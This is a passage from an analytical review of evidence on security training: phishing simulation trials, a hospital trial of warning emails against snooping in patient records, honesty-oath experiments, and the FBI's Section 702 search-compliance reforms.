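The San Diego trial shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Its least effective email, about an Outlook password, caught 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy caught 30.8%. A hospital that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December would have recorded a 94% drop in its failure rate even if nobody had learned anything. With a control group, researchers can compare trained and untrained people who received the same email. Ho and colleagues make the same objection to *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023), which reports that failures declined over time across three simulated emails at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees.

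Another figure from Tóth and colleagues is weaker evidence for training than it seems. They reported that about 70% of employees who fell for one email did not fall for another, and described these employees as 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. Employees received about ten emails each, and 5.1% of all the emails succeeded. If training had no effect and every employee had the same 5.1% chance of falling for each email, about 78% of those who fell for at least one would fall for only one.

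The figures for new employees are more informative about the gate. During hiring periods, new staff made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those caught. If everyone received a similar number of emails, their risk compared with that of other staff was at least:

(25 ÷ 10) ÷ (75 ÷ 90) = 3

New employees were therefore at least three times as likely to be caught as their colleagues, even though the training requirement applied to them. If they made up only 5% of the workforce, they were more than six times as likely.

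The implications for the gate depend on when new employees clicked, and the published results do not separate clicks before the test from clicks after it. According to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025), new employees accounted for a large share of the mistakes "until they completed the mandatory modules". If so, they had email accounts before they passed the test, and the gate did not cover the system through which the attacks arrived. If many of the clicks came after the test, scoring eight out of ten did not make new employees as careful as their colleagues.

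The course may still have helped in either case. New employees do not yet know what a normal message from HR looks like, and they might have clicked even more often without the course.

### Knowledge and behaviour

The contrast between good test scores and continued clicking appears across the wider literature. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of many kinds of security training. Trained people scored on average 1.02 standard deviations better than untrained people on knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to secure behaviour. The difference in behaviour itself was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero.

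*The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, covers literature only up to August 2023, so it omits the large trials published in 2024 and 2025, which mostly point to a smaller effect on behaviour. A test at the end of a course therefore measures the outcome that training improves most, and an organisation that relies on it will tend to overestimate how much safer its staff have become.

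Some people also keep clicking on phishing emails regardless of their training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 19,341 employees of a large research university over 17 phishing simulations. People who had clicked in one simulation clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of the repeated clicking reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

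Everyone who clicked saw a training page, and the study was not a randomised trial, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The page's content seemed to matter, though. The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explained common mental shortcuts, and when it explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails. Employees who engaged with the page were still more likely to repeat the mistake than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that mistakes in a simulation have no consequences.

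Technical protection does not depend on people paying attention. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited budgets may get more from physical security keys for logging in, or from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These can stop some attacks even after an employee has clicked on a phishing link.

### How fast training fades

Any benefit from training seems to be short-lived. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people scored better on security quizzes immediately after a course but were back to their original level four to five months later. In another study they cite, the improvement disappeared within a month. These studies tested knowledge, and the effect on clicking may fade even faster. At the San Diego hospital, employees who had finished the yearly course within the past 30 days did no better than those who were overdue.

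Fading may also help explain why the randomised trials of embedded training disagree. Training clearly reduced repeated failures in the 2021 Swiss trial, where the simulated emails arrived at least two weeks apart. It had a small effect in San Diego, where they came about once a month, and no effect or a harmful one in the 15-month trial, where they came about every two months. These results are consistent with each failure making people more alert for a few weeks. Lain and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the earlier results. But the trials differed in many other ways, and three results are too few to establish a pattern.

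If the explanation is right, a training gate is badly timed for preventing this kind of mistake. On Wayne State University's 24-month cycle, an employee who is more alert for a month after each course would lose that benefit for the other 23. Frequent short reminders would fit the evidence better, though they can fail too. In a hospital experiment, Yeng (2026) gave one group a psychological prompt before a simulated phishing email. That group clicked less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

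### Does compulsory completion explain the disagreement?

Tóth and colleagues designed their study partly in response to the 15-month trial, where training was voluntary. They argued that training might work if employees had to complete it. This is plausible because most people close a voluntary training page within seconds. It is also the main reason to expect more from a training gate than from embedded training. The results can be sorted by whether training was compulsory and whether a randomly chosen group received none.

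| Study | Compulsory completion? | Random control group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month trial | No | Yes | 16% more clicks with training |
| Ho and colleagues, page after a click | No | Yes | 1.7 points fewer failures |
| Lain and colleagues, six-week trial | Only after a second failure, in some groups | Yes | Fewer repeated failures, but no more so than with a warning email |
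| Rozema and Davis | Yes | Yes, but small | No significant difference |
| Ho and colleagues, yearly course | Yes | No | No significant relation to time since the course |
| Tóth and colleagues | Yes | No | Success rate of emails fell by about half |

Compulsory completion does not explain the pattern of results. The financial technology firm verified that employees finished its course, but the course did not work. Recent completion of the compulsory yearly course in San Diego did not help either. The study that reports a large benefit from compulsory training compared emails of varying difficulty over time and had no untrained group. The lack of a control group explains its result better than the compulsion does.

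Two studies of compulsory courses for repeat clickers also had disappointing results, but neither was a strong test. In the six-week trial, people who had to take training after failing twice did not do significantly better than similar people in the control group. Judging from the published percentages, only about 20 people in the relevant group had failed twice, so the trial could have missed even a large benefit. Ho and colleagues also describe a US study by Gordon and others of employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years. After an intensive compulsory course, these employees still failed more often than other staff. But they were the most susceptible people in the organisation to begin with, so the course may still have helped them.

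Compulsion can also do harm. CREST's *Phishing your staff* describes a laboratory experiment that varied whether people who clicked got a brief message or a compulsory course, and whether they were punished. The experiment found that simulated phishing had some benefit, but that certain forms of it can harm people's wellbeing. Fear of punishment can discourage staff from reporting incidents, even though an early report may let the security team block an attack before others click.

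A better test, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign new employees to a compulsory course, the same course made voluntary, or no course, and then send all of them the same emails for a year. Until someone runs that test, the best estimate for ordinary online phishing training is a reduction of a few percentage points at most, whether or not the training is compulsory.

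## Experiments on deliberate misuse and dishonesty

Deliberate misuse is harder to study than phishing, partly because a researcher has to know which uses of a system were legitimate. Hospitals are one of the better places to study it because their systems can log who opens each patient's record, and an employee who is not treating the patient usually has no reason to look.

### The hospital warning trial

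*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night, telling them that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

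The system kept logging both groups until the end of July. The centre later confirmed that none of the flagged visits had a work reason or the patient's authorisation. It postponed all discipline until the trial ended.

Four of the warned employees (1.8%) offended again, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%). Jiang and colleagues describe the email as 95% effective, meaning that it reduced the share of repeat offenders by 95%:

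1 − (4 ÷ 219) ÷ (90 ÷ 225) = 1 − 0.018 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.95

A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range of about 88% to 98% for the true reduction. Each hundred warnings prevented about 38 employees from offending again. The 90 repeat offenders in the control group committed 326 further violations, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the first violation. The warned group committed four, all between 20 and 70 days after it.

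In the control group, which received no warning, 60% did not offend again during the trial. If the centre had emailed everyone, about 98% would have stopped, and the centre might have credited the email for all of them.

This effect is far larger than any in the randomised phishing trials, and this trial measured verified acts rather than intentions stated in a survey. It is therefore good evidence that an employer can reduce snooping, but it has several weaknesses.

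### Weaknesses of the trial

Jiang and colleagues label the study a nonrandomised trial, yet they describe the warned employees as "randomly selected". The registry entry, reproduced on Veeva's clinical trials website, also lists the trial as randomised. If a privacy officer chose whom to warn, the officer might have picked people who seemed unlikely to offend again. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how the employees were selected or compare the two groups' jobs and past conduct. Only an extreme imbalance between the groups could produce a gap as wide as 2% against 40%, so the email probably did have a large effect, but its exact size is less certain than those figures suggest. The methods section also mentions a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to the trial and suggests careless editing.

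Culbertson, one of the authors, worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. This was a commercial interest, since the result is good publicity for such software. The university researchers analysed data with the names of staff and patients removed, so they depended on others for the record of who had received an email. It would be valuable for researchers with no commercial interest to repeat the study at another hospital.

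Of the 326 repeat violations in the control group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. Most of these employees kept returning to one person's record, as someone might when following a sick relative's test results. The centre forbids staff to look up relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation. The trial therefore mainly shows that a warning can stop employees from returning to the same patient's record. The other 13 repeat violations involved a different patient, so at most 13 unwarned employees (6%) moved on to someone new, compared with none of the warned employees.

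The trial also measured only repeat offences. All 444 employees had already broken the rule once, and they may differ from colleagues who never had. Some warned employees may have found another way to see records, such as asking a colleague to open them, which the system would not have counted against them. Part of the gap may also come from the control group growing bolder, since someone who opens a forbidden record and hears nothing for a week has reason to think that nobody checks.

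### Staff who had probably been on a course

Jiang and colleagues do not report what training the 444 employees had received. Under US health privacy law, the centre should have trained them all in its privacy policies. If it had, the trial compared training alone with training plus a warning, and the 95% is the effect of adding the warning. In that case, all 444 had broken the rule despite their training, and 90 of the unwarned employees did so again.

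The course may still have deterred some employees, since anyone it deterred would not be among the 444. The results would look the same if training had kept another 400 employees from snooping. The trial suggests that a hospital that trains its staff will still have considerable misuse to prevent, and that an email can prevent much of the repeat misuse.

The email both reminded employees of the rule and showed them that someone had noticed the violation. For an employee who had forgotten that a relative's record was off limits, the reminder may have been the useful part. To separate the two effects, the centre would have needed a third group that received a general reminder on the same night, with no hint that the system had flagged them.

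### Signing a promise

Experiments on honesty pledges come closest to testing attestations. In these experiments, people promise to be truthful and then get a chance to cheat for money.

The best-known finding in this field turned out to be wrong. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In their first experiment, which paid participants a dollar for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. The paper also included a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers, and governments tried to apply the finding.

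*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people that found no benefit from signing first. All the original authors took part in the sixth, which directly repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101. The difference in reported performance was about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in the original. The 2020 paper also notes that the two groups of insurance customers in the 2012 paper had differed by about 15,000 miles in odometer readings before the study began, which suggested that the random assignment had failed.

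The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*). *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, reported that the insurance data were fabricated and presented evidence that someone had moved participants between groups by hand in the first experiment's spreadsheet.

These failures concern where on a form people sign. An organisation considering an attestation needs to know whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues stressed that they had too little evidence to answer that.

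### Does the wording matter?

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers online. They then reported their earnings, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. They could under-report without penalty.

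People who took no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, compared with 86.2% across all the oaths. The effect was small (0.09 standard deviations), partly because most people were honest anyway. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for each wording, and the table shows a selection.

| What the oath added to a plain promise of honesty | Income declared | People who under-reported | Significantly better than no oath? |
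|---|---|---|---|
| (No oath) | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Nothing | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| The exact act: reporting final income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Most people agree that honesty is right | 87.0% | 24.3% | Yes |
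| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| A reference to one's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| A wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

Ten of the 21 oaths were significantly better than no oath. Zickfeld and colleagues estimated the effects of these ten at between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw gaps in the table. The best oath had an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. No wording was significantly better than the plain promise after adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is tentative.

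Still, oaths that named the act or the rule generally worked better than appeals to character or trust. A nurse who promises not to open the record of anyone outside her care will find it harder to excuse doing so than one who promises to uphold the hospital's values.

Other research also suggests that the average effect is small. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 results with an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an effect of 0.13 across a series of experiments, though the oath increased dishonesty in one of them.

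Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long trial in which the UK tax authority added a declaration before the VAT return and reported £200 million in extra revenue. But the declaration also mentioned penalties and prosecution, so the threat may have mattered more than the promise. A pledge on tax forms in Guatemala had no effect, and in another study students who signed a no-cheating pledge before an exam appeared to cheat more. The researchers suggested that the pledge had made cheating seem common.

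### How long a promise lasts

Zickfeld and colleagues gave half of the participants the oath before the sorting task and the other half the oath after it, immediately before they reported their income. The first group declared 85.0% of their income and the second 87.4%, compared with 82.3% without an oath. The earlier oath therefore raised the declared share by only about half as much as the later one, although the sorting took no more than two minutes. Zickfeld and colleagues considered the difference too small to be important, but the delay was also far shorter than the months that can pass between a yearly attestation and a temptation at work.

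In one experiment, Peer and colleagues gave 1,505 people two sets of number puzzles, separated by a five-minute video, and paid them for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. In the first set, people who made no pledge claimed 40% of the puzzles. Those who ticked a box to accept a pledge claimed 33%, and those who had to retype it claimed 28%.

After the video, people who had ticked the box once claimed 36%, and by the last few puzzles they were claiming almost as many as people who had made no pledge. Ticking the box again before the second set reduced the figure to 31%. People who had retyped the pledge once still claimed only 29%.

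This is discouraging for annual online tick-box attestations. Asking people to retype the words is not a reliable remedy, because Zickfeld and colleagues found no significant advantage overall. Retyping did help with their most effective oath, where people who retyped the words declared 92.4% of their income, compared with 86.9% for those who ticked a box.

Mazar and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, also worked on both these studies. Both teams registered their plans in advance and made their data available, so other researchers can check the results.

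The sums at stake were tiny, and Peer and colleagues warn against applying their findings to large frauds. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of Zickfeld's co-authors, suggests in IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) that oaths may be most useful at work when employees report information that is hard to verify. A well-logged system is the opposite case, because the employer can check what people did on it.

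### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to training and then measured real misuse of access. The hospital trial measured real misuse but tested warnings rather than training. The pledge experiments tested promises and measured cheating in online or laboratory tasks. The phishing trials tested training but measured mistakes rather than deliberate misuse. The claim that training reduces deliberate misuse therefore rests on surveys and on inference from these related experiments.

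A hospital with good monitoring could run the missing experiment without delaying anyone's training for long. It could randomly assign the month in which each new employee takes the privacy course, then compare verified violations among employees who have taken it with those among employees still waiting. This would not work at a hospital that strictly requires training before granting access, because waiting employees would have no access to misuse.

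The experiment would have to be large. If 4% of untrained staff opened a forbidden record during the study and the course reduced this to 3% (both numbers are invented), the hospital would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The warning trial needed only 444 people because everyone in it had already offended and 40% of the unwarned group offended again.

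### Advance instruction and prompt detection

A training course and an email sent on the night of a violation could both tell employees that the rule forbids looking and that the hospital monitors the records. The email proves to its recipient that the monitoring happens, which employees who only take the course have to accept on trust. In the terms of deterrence theory, the email sharply raises the recipient's estimate of the chance of detection, even though nobody has yet been punished.

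The email also arrives within hours and refers to something the employee has just done. In the pledge experiments, promises tended to work better when they named the exact act and came immediately before it. A yearly course that covers every rule is neither that specific nor that well timed. It also takes up the time of all staff, whereas the email goes only to those the system has flagged.

A course could imitate some of this by showing employees a list of the records they opened last month, or by describing recent cases that the monitoring caught. The system could also ask for a reason whenever someone opens the record of a patient they are not treating, so that the reminder comes before the violation. The hospital trial makes these ideas plausible, but it did not test them.

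A warning sent after a violation can only prevent later ones. That helped a great deal at the medical centre, where unwarned staff kept returning to the same patient's record. A warning would do little after a theft of model weights, unless the monitoring could also interrupt the transfer.

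## The FBI's training requirement for searching surveillance data

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) requires staff to train before they can search its surveillance data. None of the randomised experiments tested this kind of rule. Government lawyers check the FBI's logged searches for violations. In 2021, about 9.4% of the searches they reviewed failed the main legal test. The figure fell to 3.1% in 2022 and later to below 1%. The FBI tightened its training requirement during those years, but it also changed its software, approval rules and penalties.

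### The data and the rule for searching them

The data come from surveillance under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each target, and compel communications companies to help. The government may not target Americans, but it collects their messages when they communicate with a foreign target.

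The fullest account of how the FBI searches these data is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the FBI's parent department. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the data in the year from April 2024. Each search, or "query", looks for a term such as a name, phone number or email address. A search for a US citizen, permanent resident or company is a "US person query" and must follow extra rules.

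For every search, the user must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to bring up little else. An agent who finds an American number in a foreign terrorist's phone can probably justify searching for it. Searching for the names of everyone who visited an FBI office is probably not justified, because the agent has no specific facts suggesting that a search for each visitor would find foreign intelligence.

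Lawyers in the DOJ's National Security Division review the searches and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the search rules each year.

### Mistakes and deliberate violations

The reviewers found few serious problems at first, but violations increased from about 2016. The reviewers attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Staff often searched for many people in a single "batch job" with one shared justification, so one wrong decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with the statute and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

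The Inspector General gives figures on deliberate violations only for 12 June 2023 to 18 November 2024. In that time, the FBI decided more than 800 cases of improper searches and judged that six involved negligence. It referred one employee, who may have deliberately avoided getting approval for searches about members of the media, for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. The FBI judged the vast majority of the other violations to be innocent mistakes, such as typing errors.

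The FBI case is therefore mainly evidence about people who want to follow the rules. The low number of suspected deliberate violations does not show that training deterred anyone, because there is no comparable count from before the reforms. Reviewers may also miss an employee who invents a plausible reason for a search.

It is also not always clear whether an employee made a mistake or took a shortcut. One of the six employees the FBI classed as negligent labelled a search for a US person as a search for a foreigner so they could see the results without writing a justification. This looks like a knowing breach for convenience.

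### Violations despite training

The FBI already required training for access when the worst violations occurred. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report on which the board did not vote, the FBI had long required staff to take a course before they could use the data. But staff had to repeat the training only when the rules changed, in 2019 and 2021, or after a violation. DOJ lawyers also taught the rules in person, but they reached each field office only about once every three years.

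After the 2018 ruling, the FBI issued new guidance and training in 2019. It also made users record a justification before they could read the results of a US person query, although they could choose one from a ready-made list. In 2020 it set up an internal audit office.

Serious violations continued. Staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for people arrested in connection with the summer 2020 protests, and for members of Congress, without specific facts to justify the searches. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent".

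This is evidence that training and guidance were not enough, but the training may also have taught the rule badly. If managers misunderstand a rule, testing their staff on it will not correct the mistake. The court found the FBI's interpretation of the standard "unreasonably lenient" and said that the FBI and the DOJ's lawyers still disagreed about what the standard meant.

### The reforms since 2021

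Starting in 2021, the FBI changed the search system as well as the training. The table shows the main reforms and the Inspector General's assessments of them, which sometimes relied on the DOJ's reviewers.

| Date | Reform | Assessed effect on violations |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | Searches exclude Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include them | Major reduction |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches (all batches from September 2023) | Better compliance, according to the reviewers |
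| Autumn 2021 | Users must write their own justification for a US person query | Likely contributed to the reduction |
| Late 2021 or 2022 | Users must complete new training every year to keep access | Likely contributed to the reduction |
| March 2022 | Senior staff or lawyers must approve searches on politicians, journalists and religious groups | Likely helped |
| June 2023 | Negligent violations bring escalating penalties | Likely improved compliance |
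| April 2024 | A new law requires approval of almost every US person query and an audit of all of them | Approval likely contributed, according to the reviewers |

The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, also wrote several of the earlier reforms into statute, including the yearly training.

Official sources disagree about when that training began. The Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* dates the expanded training to 2021, while the Inspector General and the Oversight Board's staff give 2022. The National Criminal Justice Association's news summary, *FBI surveillance powers face tough fight for renewal*, dates new mandatory training to December 2021. Most likely, the FBI introduced the requirement in December 2021 and most staff took the course in 2022.

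The course had three online modules with questions throughout, and the FBI added a test at the end of each module after the 2024 law. The system also shows users short tips on the rules while they search. Almost all the people the Inspector General interviewed thought staff would benefit from a system where they could practice searches without risking a violation, but the FBI's main database is too old to include one.

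### How far violations fell

Department of Justice reviewers found that 9.4% of the searches they checked failed the standard in 2021 and 3.1% failed in 2022. The department reported that more than 99% met it by 2023. The 2024 law therefore cannot explain the initial fall in the failure rate to below 1%, although it may have helped to keep the rate there.

The earlier percentages are rough. Reviewers usually sampled 20 to 30 field offices over short periods, and the pandemic limited their visits, according to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A single person could also distort the results. From December 2023 to May 2024, the violation rate across all types was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

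The figures for the year after the 2024 law are more complete, because the reviewers checked every search that the FBI had labelled as a US person query. There were about 9,089. Of these, 127 (1.4%) broke some rule and 68 (0.7%) failed the standard itself. The causes of those 68 failures were:

- 37 typing errors, which meant that the user searched for the wrong term
- 13 searches that were too broad, mostly because the user left out a limit that a lawyer had approved
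- 18 searches without enough facts to justify them

A course on the legal standard is most relevant to the last group, which made up only about one in 500 searches. But a lawyer now had to approve US person queries in advance, except in emergencies. The low failure rate therefore reflects the lawyers' understanding of the rule as well as the users', so it is weak evidence of how well the users would do on their own.

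Searches for foreigners are a better test of the users because most offices do not require a lawyer to approve them. The reviewers checked 10,667 searches that staff at 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labelled as non-US. They found 149 violations, also 1.4%. Of these, 64 were really searches for a US person, and another 43 came from a single user looking for spam to remove. The remaining 42 included typing errors, missing limits and misunderstandings of the standard. Trained staff thus seem to apply the rule well without a lawyer, although searches for foreigners are also easier to justify.

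The improvement was largest for batch jobs, which produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021. After September 2023, when every batch needed a lawyer's approval, the Inspector General reported only two searches in batches that failed the standard. Staff also ran far fewer batches. The FBI approved 51 in the three months to May 2022 and 29 in the 21 months from September 2023.

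The way the DOJ counts violations exaggerates the change in how often people made mistakes. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, if two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the standard, all 50 searches can count as violations. A lawyer who stops one bad batch may therefore prevent hundreds of recorded violations, while a course that stops one bad individual search prevents only one.

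### Separating training from the other reforms

The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single reform because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The evidence is strongest for the change in the default setting. Before 2021, users who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they remembered to exclude it, and many did so without realising it. Once the system excluded that data by default, most accidental searches stopped, whether or not users knew the rule any better.

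That change could account for much of the fall in the failure rate. Suppose that staff ran 100,000 searches in 2021 and 9,400 failed the standard, of which 6,500 were accidental (the number of searches and the accidental share are invented). If the new default stopped those 6,500 and nothing else changed, 2,900 failures would remain among 93,500 searches:

2,900 ÷ 93,500 = 3.1%

This is the failure rate the reviewers found in 2022. The share of accidental searches is unknown, so the calculation shows only that the rate could have fallen this far even if training had no effect.

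The Inspector General argued that persistent training "cannot help but enhance awareness" of the rules and has therefore probably reduced violations, especially those caused by misunderstanding. This is plausible, and the DOJ's reviewers also thought that users understood the standard better in 2022 and 2023. But the Inspector General's review did not measure the effect of training. It does not compare people who had taken the new course with people who had not, or give test scores from before and after the course.

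Two audits by the FBI's own audit office suggest when compliance improved. In a sample of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021, 82% met the standard. In a second sample of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022, 96% did.

The new default and the approval of large batches were in force for all or most of the second period, but the yearly training can have covered only its last four months. If the failure rate had stayed at 18% for the first five months, and the searches were spread evenly over the nine, the overall rate would have been at least:

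5 ÷ 9 × 18% = 10%

That holds even if nobody made a mistake after the training began. The actual rate was 4%, so a large part of the improvement probably came before the new course. This is only a rough check, because the samples included other surveillance data and the FBI issued new guidance in November 2021. But it is consistent with the technical changes having caused most of the early improvement.

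The FBI could have learned more about the new course's effect by starting it earlier in some randomly chosen field offices than in others. At least one medium-sized office has required written justifications and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those about foreigners. Comparing its violations with those of similar offices would still help to show what these checks add to training.

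### Suspension and retraining

Since June 2023 the FBI has also used training as part of its response to violations. After a first negligent violation, an employee loses access until they have retaken all the mandatory courses and had individual training with an FBI lawyer. After a second within 24 months, they must also attend one of the DOJ's reviews, and a lawyer must approve all their searches for two weeks to a year. A third leads to another suspension while a senior official decides whether the employee should keep access.

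The FBI's Inspection Division investigates staff suspected of intentional or reckless misconduct. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board give the example of an employee searching the data for information about a romantic interest. In such a case, the FBI immediately suspends the employee's access until the matter is resolved.

Sources differ on whether an ordinary violation automatically leads to suspension of access. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, states that everyone involved in a violation immediately loses access pending a review. The Inspector General found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it, for instance after a typing error. The practice may have changed since the Inspector General's review, or the fact sheet may have simplified it. Some employees waited several months for a decision.

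All six employees whom the FBI found negligent lost access and had to retrain. Five had applied the search standard carelessly, for example by running searches that the FBI's training specifically identified as unlikely to meet it. The training did not prevent these violations, but it made them easier to judge because the FBI could point to what it had taught.

The people the Inspector General interviewed said nobody had committed a second negligent violation. This is weak evidence that retraining works, because with only six people and a short follow-up, there might have been no repeat violations even without retraining. The suspension, the conversation with a lawyer and knowing that someone was watching could also have changed their behaviour, as the warning email seems to have done in the hospital trial.

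### Far fewer searches

The number of searches fell even more sharply than the failure rate. The government estimates the number of US person queries by the FBI as follows, in years that run from December to November:

| Year ending in November | US person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures leave out repeated searches for the same term, so they are not directly comparable with the 9,089 searches that the reviewers checked. The 2021 peak was also unusual, coming mainly from large batches of searches in an investigation of foreign cyberattacks on US infrastructure. But the number still fell by more than 99% between 2020 and 2025.

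Much of the early drop in searches followed the new default and was probably desirable, since many of the earlier searches had been accidental. The later drop is harder to interpret. FBI and DOJ staff suggested to the Inspector General that the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment were discouraging searches. Some employees called the penalties "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But none of the users interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search, and nobody had studied the causes systematically.

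If staff avoid doubtful searches, the failure rate falls even if they understand the rules no better. They may also avoid some lawful and useful searches, and several officials worried that this could cause the FBI to miss threats. According to Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, the DOJ has heard anecdotally that some staff read through the data manually instead of searching them. Searches are easy to log and count, but a fall in their number could partly reflect staff switching to a less efficient way of reading the same messages.

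Training might discourage some people from keeping their access, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of this size. Users take the course once a year, while the written justification and the lawyer's approval add work to each US person query.

### The critics' case

Civil liberties groups doubt that the FBI can solve the problem through internal rules. The *FISA Section 702 Issue Brief* from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) lists official assurances about training that were followed by further violations. In 2013 the government reported that the FBI had "substantially expanded its training program", and in 2016 that it had retrained relevant staff. Yet the court's 2018 opinion described thousands of improper searches, including batches covering more than 70,000 people with access to FBI systems and buildings. CDT wants a judge to review searches for information about Americans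 before the FBI can make them.

CDT also multiplied the number of searches in 2022 by a violation rate from a limited sample, and estimated that FBI staff made more than 8,000 improper searches that year. Applying the 3.1% failure rate to the official count of 119,383 searches gives about 3,700, but this leaves out violations of other rules. Either figure is large for a year in which most of the new controls were already in force.

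The brief appeared before the results for 2023 and later, which look much better than it predicted. The history it recounts is still useful evidence about training, because the FBI repeatedly expanded its courses before 2021 without solving the problem. Lasting improvement came only after the FBI changed the default setting and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches.

### Searches that escaped the count

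The official rates cover only searches that the FBI recognised and recorded. They can miss mislabelled searches, because the audit of all US person queries relies on users to label them correctly. In samples of searches labelled as non-US, reviewers found that 66 (0.6%) were for US persons. One user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of these errors, which up-to-date training might have prevented.

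A larger gap came from a filter in the FBI's main database. After running a search, users could select one person from a list of participants and see only that person's communications. The filter had existed since 2014, but the DOJ's lawyers noticed it only in August 2024. They later decided that each use counted as a separate search. The system had not recorded these searches or asked users for a justification and approval, so nobody can tell how many broke the rules.

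The DOJ switched off the filter in early 2025 and allowed it again after the FBI changed it to record each use. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board consider the risk to privacy minimal, because the filter almost always showed part of what the user had already found. The DOJ's lawyers thought most of the filtered searches would have met the main standard if the original search had.

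The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argues that the reported improvement cannot be accepted at face value because nobody audited the filtered searches. This objection is stronger against the 98.6% rate of full compliance than against the low failure rate on the main standard. If staff had used the filter for US persons a hypothetical 1,000 times without approval, there would have been 1,127 violations in 10,089 searches, for a full compliance rate of about 89%.

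The surveillance court renewed the programme for another year on 17 March 2026 but objected to similar filtering tools at agencies with access to the raw data, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cited the New York Times. The Brennan Center, also drawing on press reports, described another FBI tool that let staff search without following the 2024 law, apparently with the DOJ's approval. The National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency reportedly used similar tools.

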